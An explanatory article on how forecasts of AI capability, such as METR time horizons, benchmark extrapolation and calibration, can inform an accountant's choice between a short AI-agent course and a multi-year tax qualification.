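# Forecasting what AI will soon be able to do, as a guide to what professionals should learn

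## What can a forecast of AI ability tell someone choosing what to learn?

A forecast of AI ability estimates which tasks AI systems will do well at a stated date. It matters to anyone choosing what to learn because training takes time. When a student finishes training and starts work, AI may already do part of the same job.

An accountant in Britain in December 2026 might be choosing between a two-month course in running AI agents and a specialist qualification as a Chartered Tax Adviser. (Agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step jobs using tools such as spreadsheets and accounting software.) Most students need two to three years for the seven tax exams, according to the Chartered Institute of Taxation's *CTA Qualification*. The training company BPP puts the time at 18 to 24 months for someone who already holds an accounting qualification. To sit exams in May, new students must register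 with the institute by the end of December, so the accountant has little time to decide.

If the accountant starts in January 2027, the agent course ends in March 2027 and the tax qualification around January 2029. Each skill must then keep its value for long enough to repay its cost, which is called the payback period. Suppose, with invented figures, that the course costs £4,000 in fees and lost working time and brings in an extra £400 a month. Its payback period is ten months, ending in January 2028. If the tax qualification costs £24,000, counted the same way, and brings in an extra £800 a month, its payback period is thirty months, ending in mid-2031. The accountant therefore needs a forecast of what AI will be able to do between March 2027 and January 2028 to judge the course, and between 2029 and 2031 to judge the qualification. Near-term forecasts look six to twenty-four months ahead.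 Those made in January 2027 cover most of the course's payback period, but they end in January 2029, around when the qualification's payback period begins.

### The vocabulary of a forecast

The capability frontier separates tasks that the best available AI systems do acceptably from tasks they do not. In December 2026, much of programming and mathematics lies inside it. The blog post *Don't Treat AI's Skillset as Static* (Philosophical Multicore, 2026) recounts that AI began writing code on its own only in 2025 and was settling century-old conjectures every week by August 2026. The best agents also complete most of a junior auditor's paperwork correctly in minutes, but not reliably enough for the work to go unchecked.

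Researchers locate the frontier with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a method of scoring. In *FinancialAuditBench*, Huang, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven AI models 45 workpapers from the audits of six invented companies. A workpaper is a spreadsheet in which auditors record their tests, evidence and conclusions. Licensed auditors prepared or reviewed the reference answers, and each workpaper had about ten scored checks.

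A benchmark is saturated when scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates better systems from worse. On a 100-question test, for example, scores of 97 and 98 differ by one question, which luck can explain. FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, is most of the way to saturation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 percent on the hardest tier in early 2026, and its later Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The score can rise by only 12 more points, however much the AI improves. This limit is one reason forecasters also track time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that an AI completes with a stated probability.

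A forecast usually gives a middle value and a range. If five people forecast the share of those audit workpapers that the best agent will complete without a scored error in December 2027, and answer 70, 80, 85, 90 and 97 percent, the median forecast is the middle answer, 85 percent. A single forecaster's median is the value that they think the result is equally likely to fall above or below. An 80 percent interval of 72 to 96 usually means that the forecaster sees a one in ten chance of a result below 72 and a one in ten chance of a result above 96. The ends of the range can matter more than the middle. If the agent course stays valuable only while agents get at least one workpaper in twenty wrong, it would still be valuable at the median of 85 percent but not at 96 percent, the top of the interval.

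Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches results. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events an 80 percent chance, about 80 percent of them happen. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration for AI agents that rate their own chances of success, and the same calculation works for people. Predictions are grouped by stated confidence, and the gap between average confidence and the share that came true is calculated for each group. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. If a forecaster makes ten predictions at 80 percent and ten at 60 percent, and six in each group come true, the gaps are 20 points and zero, and the average error is 10 points.

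An overconfident forecast can reverse a decision about what to learn. Suppose a skill costs £10,000 to learn and will bring in £30,000 if AI cannot do the work by the forecast date, and nothing if it can. A learner who trusts an 80 percent chance of automation expects £6,000 back and decides against learning it. But if predictions made at 80 percent come true only half the time, the expected return was £15,000 and the learner should have gone ahead.

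### From a test score to the value of a skill

The accountant could not decide what to learn from a forecast of benchmark scores alone, even a perfect one. AI's test performance, its reliability, its adoption by employers and the resulting value of a human skill all change at different speeds, and that value can rise or fall.

A single experiment shows the gap between test performance and reliability. The best model that Huang and colleagues tried, Claude Opus 5.5, satisfied 95.84 percent of the checks. It satisfied every check on a workpaper in 69.17 percent of attempts, and did so in all eight attempts on 20 of the 45 workpapers (44.44 percent). The drop from 96 to 69 percent comes mostly from requiring every check to pass, since a model with a 96 percent chance on each of ten checks would pass them all about 65 percent of the time. If every attempt at every workpaper had the same 69 percent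 chance of success, eight successes in a row would happen only about 5 percent of the time. The actual figure is 44 percent because the agent is fairly dependable on those 20 workpapers and less dependable on the other 25.

An accountant who knew which were which could hand over the 20 and watch the rest, and a course in running agents would have to teach roughly that knowledge. Some of it is auditing knowledge. For example, agents repeatedly checked sums owed by customers against a receipts report written by the client, when they should have used the bank statement. A person has to know why that is wrong to catch it. Agents could save a lot of time. Their median runs took seven to twelve minutes, compared with the auditors' own estimates of two to twelve hours, though those estimates leave out senior review and repairs.

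How much guidance a task gives the agent also matters. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested month-end bookkeeping with short requests that described no method and seldom named a file, whereas the audit workpapers came with a template that set out the procedures. GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied 89 percent of the checks on the audit workpapers but 51.5 percent on the bookkeeping, and no model got more than 2.6 percent of the bookkeeping tasks fully right on all eight tries. Yet AI had already passed the profession's own exams in 2023, when GPT-4 averaged 85.1 percent across four of them. The claim that AI can do accounting was a fair summary of those exam results, but it was a poor guide to how well AI would handle the month-end close.

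The best bookkeeping score on the leaderboard for Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* has since risen from 56.4 percent in July to 71.5 percent in late November 2026. In the meantime Mercor, the company that built the test with the payments firm Ramp, cut it from 160 tasks to 100, so some of the rise may not reflect progress. Higher scores may also bring little improvement in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues compared 15 models released over 24 months and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their models are older than the ones in the audit study, and the pattern may have changed since. A forecaster who projects a score to December 2027 would still need to estimate separately how often the agent will repeat it.

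Employers then have to adopt the technology, and estimates of how many have done so vary by source. In the US Census Bureau's business survey for 21 September to 4 October 2026, 24.6 percent of businesses reported using AI, up from 17.3 percent in November 2025, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, calculates a higher rate, 40.7 percent, for firms with 250 or more staff. Among businesses in Ramp's payment records, 55.9 percent paid for an AI product in September. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said that their organisation regularly used AI somewhere. Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, compares these figures and points out that reported use, payment and financial return are different measures. The most relevant figure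 for the accountant may come from the *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026) by Thomson Reuters, which sells software to the professions it surveyed. In that report, 40 percent of respondents in law, tax, accounting and neighbouring fields said that their organisations used generative AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier.

Anthropic's models went from under 10 percent to 88 percent on FrontierMath's hardest tier within months, while the share of American businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points in nearly a year, according to Census figures. These figures measure different things, and a learner who treats the first as a forecast of the second will expect change in the office much too soon. Adoption also seems easier to predict than ability, at least over six months. At the start of 2025, about 9 percent of firms expected to be using AI by midyear, and actual use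 came out close to that, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). In late 2025, the expectation was just over 20 percent and the outcome just over 21, according to TechInformed, reporting on a paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. Firms' predictions were less accurate in 2023, when they expected the share to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14 percent.

Firms that use AI may not use it much. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 69 percent of the firms used AI, yet nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Executives predicted a 0.7 percent cut in jobs at their firms over the next three years, while employees predicted a 0.5 percent rise.

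The value of a skill once AI has spread depends on demand, which forecasts of AI ability don't predict. *Which skills will be most valuable in the future?*, a guide from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, contrasts tax returns with taxi rides. People file taxes only once a year, so cheaper filing means less money for accountants. Ride-hailing apps made taxis cheaper and easier to use, and people took far more rides. Drivers' pay fell by about 20 percent, but the number of drivers tripled. The same improvement in AI could shrink the market for preparing simple returns and leave the market for difficult tax advice intact, or enlarge it if more clients can afford to ask.

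### Learning times and forecast horizons

Most AI training for finance staff is short, while the older professional routes take years. Coursera offers an online course in building finance agents, and Singapore's SMU Academy (2026) offers a certificate in designing and deploying agents. Imperial College London's *AI in Finance* is a £1,650 course for senior managers. The course directory StudyNext lists a graduate certificate in Australia. In April, the accountants' professional body, AICPA and CIMA (2026), launched a programme worth up to 42 credits of continuing education.

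| Training | Time to finish | End of training, against a forecast 6 to 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate in AI agents (SMU Academy) | 12 days of teaching | Before the forecast window |
| Building finance agents (Coursera) | 3 weeks, at 10 hours a week | Before the window |
| AI for finance leaders (Imperial College London) | 6 weeks | Before the window |
| Graduate certificate in AI for finance (StudyNext) | 6 months, part time | At its near edge |
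| Chartered Tax Adviser, for a qualified accountant (BPP) | 18 to 24 months | At its far edge |
| Chartered Tax Adviser, most students (Chartered Institute of Taxation) | 2 to 3 years | At its far edge or beyond |
| Medical school (80,000 Hours) | 8 years | Far beyond |

For a course that takes weeks, today's AI is a fair guide to what AI will be able to do when the course ends, and the forecast is needed for the months afterward, when the learner benefits from the training. A certificate that takes six months to a year fits the forecast window best, since both the end of the course and much of the benefit can fall inside it. A three- or four-year degree ends after the window, and a medical residency starts only after the eight years in the last row. For those, a forecast to the end of 2028 describes AI during the training but not during the career.

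The practice of checking training plans against AI forecasts comes largely from career advice. A decade ago, 80,000 Hours told many people to learn to code, which worked out well for those who did. It now calls that choice far more ambiguous, favours skills that are quick to learn relative to their value, and considers eight years of medical school much riskier than it was. In 2025 and 2026, management writers described forecasting as part of the job. Nate's Newsletter's *Executive Briefing* includes "capability forecasting" in a set of skills called "frontier operations", and the software company Red Hat has repeated the list in its advice to technology managers.

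Short training also carries a risk, because skill in using AI can become obsolete faster than the older skills around it. In 2023, some people worked hard to become "LLM whisperers", who knew which phrasings got better work from large language models. Philosophical Multicore observes that within a couple of years, the models understood plain requests and this skill gave almost no advantage. A course built around the quirks of the agents of January 2027 could likewise become obsolete before the end of the ten months in which it was expected to be useful.

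## How is a trend in AI ability extended into next year?

To judge whether a course in running agents will pay for itself, the accountant needs to estimate how much AI will have improved by January 2028. Forecasters usually extrapolate, which means they measure how fast an ability has been growing, assume the rate will hold and calculate the level it will reach. Deciding what to measure and how much of the past to count is harder than the arithmetic, and two forecasters with the same starting point can reach estimates for next year that differ by a factor of five.

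Some forecasters extend the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Others extend the trend in scores on a single benchmark, or on an index that combines many benchmarks.

### From human timings to a time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, published its first time horizons in March 2025. Its tasks come from software work and range from looking up a fact to training a simple machine-learning system. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) set out the estimation procedure in detail in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

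METR first measures how long each task takes a person. Software engineers make timed attempts at each task, usually about four in total, and a scoring program checks whether each attempt succeeded. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives one very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average would. If one engineer needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For 29 percent of the tasks, METR had no valid timing, in some cases because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

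The AI then attempts the same tasks alone, several times each, with the same instructions and the same scoring. The time that the AI takes doesn't count. For each AI, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On the right, α is higher for a more capable AI, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At the 50 percent time horizon, success and failure are equally likely and the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. At the 80 percent horizon, the odds are four to one and the log-odds are 1.39, so log₂(t) = (α − 1.39)/β, which is always shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

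*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reports that METR found a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. The longer time is about 5.5 times the shorter, or nearly two and a half doublings. The log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between the two horizons, so β is about 0.57 per doubling. On the fitted curve, GPT-5 would succeed 64 percent of the time on tasks half as long as its 50 percent horizon (69 minutes) and 36 percent of the time on tasks twice as long (just over four and a half hours).

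Results on any single task are less mixed than those percentages suggest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI tried the same task repeatedly, all the attempts ended the same way in 83 percent of cases. If the attempts had been independent, with the fitted chances of success, that would have happened in only about 60 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore mostly means that the AI can do about half of the two-hour tasks and can't do the rest.

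An employer is likely to care more about the 80 percent horizon, but it is less reliable. METR (2026) explained in January that both horizons come from a single curve with two parameters, so the 80 percent one is not an independent measurement. If an AI gets better at very long tasks, its curve becomes flatter, which can shorten its 80 percent horizon even if it is no worse at short tasks.

### The doubling time

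To turn horizons into a forecast, METR plots each leading model's horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. The points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the doubling time. If H₀ is the present horizon and d is the doubling time in months, the horizon after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

A horizon of five hours that doubles every six months grows to 20 hours in a year. The formula can also be used to estimate when the horizon will reach a length L, which takes d × log₂(L/H₀) months, where d is the doubling time in months and H₀ is the starting horizon. Going from five hours to a 40-hour working week takes three doublings, which is 21 months if each doubling takes seven months and about 13 months if each takes 4.3.

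In March 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon doubled about every seven months, based on models released since 2019. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the task set, enlarging it from 170 to 228 tasks, and remeasured 14 models. The estimated doubling time for the whole period did not change, but the estimates for recent years became much shorter.

| Models included | Set of tasks | Doubling time | Horizon after a year, from 5 hours |
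|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | Original, or revised where available | 7 months | 16 hours |
| 2023 onward | Original | 5.4 months | 23 hours |
| 2023 onward | Revised | 4.3 months | 35 hours |
| 2024 onward | Original | 3.6 months | 50 hours |
| 2024 onward | Revised | 2.9 months | 88 hours |

Even rounding matters. METR's long-run figure is 196 days, which it calls seven months, and the unrounded figure gives 18 hours instead of 16.

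Part of the change came from revising the set of tasks, which lowered the time horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. This made the trend line steeper even though the models were the same. METR also had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, the tasks that distinguish the newest models from one another.

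The choice between a long record and a short one depends on whether progress has really sped up. A long record contains more models, so one odd result matters less, but it misleads if the rate has changed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that several measures of ability began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. This finding is a reason to use the recent rate when forecasting ability in programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to check.

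METR stopped adding models to its original time horizon chart in May 2026 and published new measurements in November in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time on the earlier chart as four months. It also reports that, with much longer tasks added, some abilities are still growing exponentially, although models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. The usual doubling time given for checkable software tasks has fallen from seven months to about four since March 2025.

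### Cotra's forecast for 2026

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used this method on 14 January 2026 and had to revise the result within weeks (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours. Growth at the 2019–2025 rate implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because recent growth might have been faster, she raised her median to 24 hours, with a one in five chance of a result below about 15 hours and the same chance of one above about 40.

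Under the formula, her median corresponds to a doubling time of 5.3 months, and the ends of her range correspond to 7.6 and 4.0 months. About two weeks later, METR published a revised estimate of 4.3 months, already close to the fast end of her range.

In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic had released the model only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the estimate implied that the horizon was doubling every two months. Because the interval was so wide, Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months. In March she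 guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

Much of that revision comes from the new starting point. At her original doubling time of 5.3 months, a time horizon of 12 hours in February grows to about 44 hours in December, almost twice her first median. To reach 100 hours by then, it would have to double about every 3.3 months, which is within the range of METR's estimates for models since 2024. Someone planning their learning can update the starting point in the same way each time METR measures a new model. The update may come late, though, because METR lacks the capacity to test every release and measures some long after they appear, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

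Cotra also doubts that the time horizon will keep its meaning beyond a few weeks of work. People can't usefully divide an hour of debugging among colleagues, because each step depends on the one before, but they can divide a month's work and nearly always divide projects that take years. If most long projects are made up of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, with some agents dividing up the work and others carrying it out. The measured horizon would then rise sharply. Cotra expects this to work only in part, since people on a project rely on an understanding of the whole that written plans don't capture. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might itself take two months.

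### Extending a single benchmark score

A benchmark score can't keep rising at the same rate, because it can't exceed 100 percent. If a score rises from 2 to 40.7 percent in a year, a straight line takes it to 79 percent the next year and 118 percent the year after. Forecasters avoid this by extending the trend in the score's log-odds. A score of 50 percent has odds of one to one, and 80 percent has odds of four to one. Adding the same amount to the log-odds each year multiplies the odds by the same factor, so the score moves quickly in the middle of the range and slowly near the ends.

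The choice of starting point can greatly change a forecast, as scores on the FrontierMath benchmark show. At the beginning of December 2024, the best score was about 2 percent. Later that month, OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 with a score of about 24 percent. A year later, the best score was 40.7 percent.

Two forecasters whose starting dates are a few weeks apart reach forecasts for 2026 that differ by 36 points. The one who starts from a score of 2 percent calculates that the odds rose from 0.02 to 0.69, a factor of about 34. Another year at that rate would bring the odds to 23 to one, or a score of 96 percent at the end of 2026. The one who starts from 24 percent calculates that the odds rose from 0.32 to 0.69, a factor of 2.2, which would lead to a score of 60 percent after another year at that rate.

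By September 2026, the best score was 94 percent, according to Benjamin Todd's October review of AI forecasts. Three-quarters of the way through the year, the steep projection was about 91 percent and the shallow one about 55 percent. The forecaster who counted the leap to o3 as part of the trend, in effect expecting another gain of the same size, was nearly right, though excluding it as a one-off would have seemed more careful at the time.

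The scores don't all come from the same version of the test. OpenAI measured the 24 percent itself, on an early set of 180 problems. Epoch AI, which maintains FrontierMath, later used a set of 290, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10 percent on it. Starting from 10 percent instead of 24 raises the projection for the end of 2026 from 60 to 81 percent. The 40.7 percent also leaves out the hardest tier, which Epoch AI scores separately, so the comparison with September is valid only if the 94 percent leaves it out too.

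Guessing can also distort the calculation. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, so pure guessing scores 25 percent. In Epoch AI's published results, Claude 2 (July 2023) scored 35 percent, o1-mini (September 2024) scored 60 percent and Grok 4 (July 2025) scored 87 percent. Extending the log-odds of the first two scores to July 2025 gives 75 percent. If the forecaster counts only the part of each score above 25 percent, the same method gives 81 percent, which is closer to Grok 4's actual score but still too low.

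### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Any one benchmark tracks progress for only a short time. While a test is still very hard, a model that barely fails it and a model that would never pass it can both score zero, as Epoch AI points out in its introduction to benchmark indexes. Later, when models score near the maximum, the test can no longer separate them either. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into a single scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models.

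Their method gives each model m an ability, C, and each benchmark b a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is:

score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D))

Here σ is the S-shaped function that turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. If its ability is one unit higher and the slope is 2, the log-odds are 2 and the score should be 88 percent. A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. This lets researchers compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores link the tests. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so the researchers set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1.

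The formula also gives a reason to use log-odds as the scale for a single benchmark. If ability rises by the same amount each year, the log-odds of each benchmark's score rise in a straight line, with a slope that depends on the benchmark.

On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The best models had been improving by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Because these units are hard to interpret, Ho and colleagues fitted a formula that converts ability, C, into a METR time horizon of exp(3.69 × C − 4.58) minutes. The formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours, whereas METR originally measured 2 hours 17 minutes. At 0.55 units a year, the horizon doubles about every four months.

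Starting from GPT-5's release in August 2025, half a year of growth at the usual rate raises the frontier on the index to about 2.93, which the formula converts to a little over eight hours. In February 2026, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. The forecast was too low, but it was well inside METR's wide interval and closer than a forecast from the seven-month doubling time would have been. Ho and colleagues also extended the line three years ahead, to October 2028, and forecast a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

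A single index score doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Claude models scored better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. An accountant who wants to know how well AI reads scanned invoices can't tell from a gain in the index, because the gain could come entirely from better programming.

Recent evidence suggests that 0.55 units a year is now too slow for at least one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) The results from Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one sudden jump with no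 change in the underlying rate, but adding its unreleased models made the acceleration visible. Forecasters outside the company can't plot those models, so their trend lines may lag behind a change in pace by several months.

### Whether the curve will flatten

Every method so far assumes that growth continues at some past rate. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, in which growth speeds up, passes an inflection point and then levels off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted such a curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. They found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

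The S-curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the two fits are not directly comparable. They minimised errors in the horizon itself, so a one-hour error on a 2025 model counted far more than a tenfold error on GPT-2. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so a tenfold error counted equally for every model.

Results from later models are more direct evidence against this S-curve, which reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours on METR's original tasks, so an inflection point at that time would put the ceiling at three to four hours. Opus 4.5, which Ge and colleagues did not include, had a horizon of 4.8 hours on the same tasks. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours on the revised tasks, an increase too large for the change of tasks to explain.

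The same paper contains a version of the argument that has held up better. It treats an AI's ability as the product of two technologies, the underlying language model and the reasoning added to it, each with its own S-curve. Ge and colleagues date the inflection point of the underlying models to November 2024 and that of reasoning to June 2026. They prove that the product of several S-curves can look exponential as long as new curves keep being added, and that it levels off after the last one. If they are right, a forecaster who extends the exponential is assuming another breakthrough of the same kind.

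METR's November measurements, five months after that second date, still showed exponential growth on checkable tasks, and Anthropic's pace had gone up. This is evidence against an early slowdown but not proof, because growth is still fast just after an inflection point. According to *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable curves fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster can allow for this by giving some probability to AI hardly improving beyond its present level. In that case, the accountant would still be supervising today's agents, with today's mistakes, in 2027.

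### How sound the measurements are

Nguyen and Fithian found that a doubling of the time horizon does not always represent the same gain in ability. They recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs on METR's 228 tasks, using a flexible curve in place of METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Their curve is nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so half-hour tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their estimates predicted results on tasks held back from the fitting better than the standard method did, on all 12 measures they used.

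The flat stretch could affect the doubling time. The leading models crossed it between 2023 and early 2025, so the fast growth that METR measured from 2023 or 2024 onward includes an easy part. But growth was no slower afterward. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of one hour on the revised tasks, and Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is a doubling every 3.3 months.

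Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted their own estimates of each AI's general ability, without converting them back into human time, the result followed METR's chart almost exactly. But they warn that tasks longer than the present limit of about 30 hours may bring new flat or steep stretches, and a forecast for 2027 has to extend into that unknown range.

The human timings are another weak point, because METR treats them as exact when it calculates horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) recalculated the horizons and their doubling time with the uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent. If the timings were consistently too long or too short by the usual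 difference between one engineer and another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the slope, because it moves the whole line up or down equally. For a learner, it changes the forecast date at which AI reaches a given task length. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at a doubling time of 4.3 months. That is half the payback period of the accountant's agent course and a small part of a three-year qualification.

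ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to better engineers. If it did, the recorded times for those tasks are shorter than an ordinary engineer would need. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the measured one.

METR's corrections show that its results have become more fragile as AI models have come closer to solving all of its tasks. In March, METR (2026) fixed a mistake in its statistical model that had made recent 50 percent horizons too long. The fix shortened them by up to 20 percent and had less effect on older AI models. A 20 percent cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the recent pace.

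A more basic objection, made in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, is that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like the degrees on a thermometer, so a small step in a benchmark score can be a large gain in ability. If that is right, claims that AI in general is speeding up or slowing down have no clear meaning. Forecasts about a specific test are still possible, because anyone can check whether a score reached 94 percent. But they help a learner only as far as the test resembles the work, which has to be judged separately for each occupation.

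### What a trend line leaves out

Forecasters can't extend a trend for an ability that AI doesn't yet have, because there is no past record of it. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025), an essay published by Epoch AI, collects forecasts that failed for this reason. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well only where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Machine learning made that assumption obsolete within a decade. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could do that did not mention programming, mathematics, image generation or answering questions. Someone who extended the trends in Ng's table would have predicted improvements in the abilities it listed but missed the ones that mattered most in 2025.

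Erdil instead asks how hard a task is in principle. A forecaster can use the human brain to estimate how much computing power and experience are enough to learn the task, then compare those amounts with what AI developers already have. AI should first master tasks for which it has plenty of data and for which evolution has not given people a highly efficient method. Erdil therefore considers scientific work more exposed to AI than a 2023 study of language models suggested, and physical skills less so.

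Extrapolating a trend predicts the order of events more easily than their dates. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable where AI already has some competence, and recommends looking beyond present abilities mainly for forecasts more than a few years ahead. The accountant's two options fit this distinction fairly well. A trend line is useful for judging the agent course, which depends on bookkeeping and audit tasks that AI already does in part. The benefits of the tax qualification start in 2029, by which time AI may be doing kinds of work that no benchmark measured in 2026.

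A trend line that fits test results can also mispredict how well AI does at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated METR horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own staff's use of AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI has reported that its models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on METR's original tasks.

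A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if progress on real work followed the same trend, it would run about 22 months behind the tests at a doubling time of 4.3 months. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations, which would mean the delay is getting longer. These figures come from AI research, where the companies have a strong incentive to use their best models. The time horizon may not work at all outside software, because Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues found human time to be a poor predictor of AI success across a broad range of work tasks. An accountant can use the doubling time to estimate how soon AI will handle longer programming jobs, but has no comparable figure for a month-end close.

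## How accurate have forecasts one to two years ahead been?

Since 2021, most forecasts of AI test scores and AI companies' revenue have been too low, sometimes by a wide margin. Forecasts about robots and public opinion have more often been too high, as have many of individuals' boldest public predictions. An accountant who assumed that all AI forecasts are too low would therefore adjust some of them in the wrong direction.

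The evidence comes from a few surveys and contests whose organisers later compared the forecasts with what happened. The results differ partly because the organisers put different questions to very different groups of people.

### The first contests, 2021 and 2022

In mid-2021, the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest with the forecasting company Hypermind. The entrants were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on political and economic questions. They predicted the best scores AI would achieve a year later on two benchmarks, MMLU and MATH. MMLU has multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects, and MATH has problems from high-school mathematics competitions.

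The best MMLU score at the time was 44 percent. The superforecasters expected 57 percent by June 2022, and the result was 68 percent. On MATH, they expected a rise from about 7 percent to about 13 percent and thought a score above 20 percent extremely unlikely, but the result was 50 percent. Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH was even lower, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

Steinhardt's mid-2022 forecasts of the July 2023 scores were far closer than any in the first contest. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th, where the 50th is his median. Two results are too few to establish that he had become well calibrated.

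The larger Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts between June and October 2022, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. On four questions about AI, both groups gave low probabilities to what happened. The figures come from the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

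| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| The score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

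Four misses in the same direction are harder to explain as bad luck than one, but all four results came from the same advance in language models, so they aren't four independent tests.

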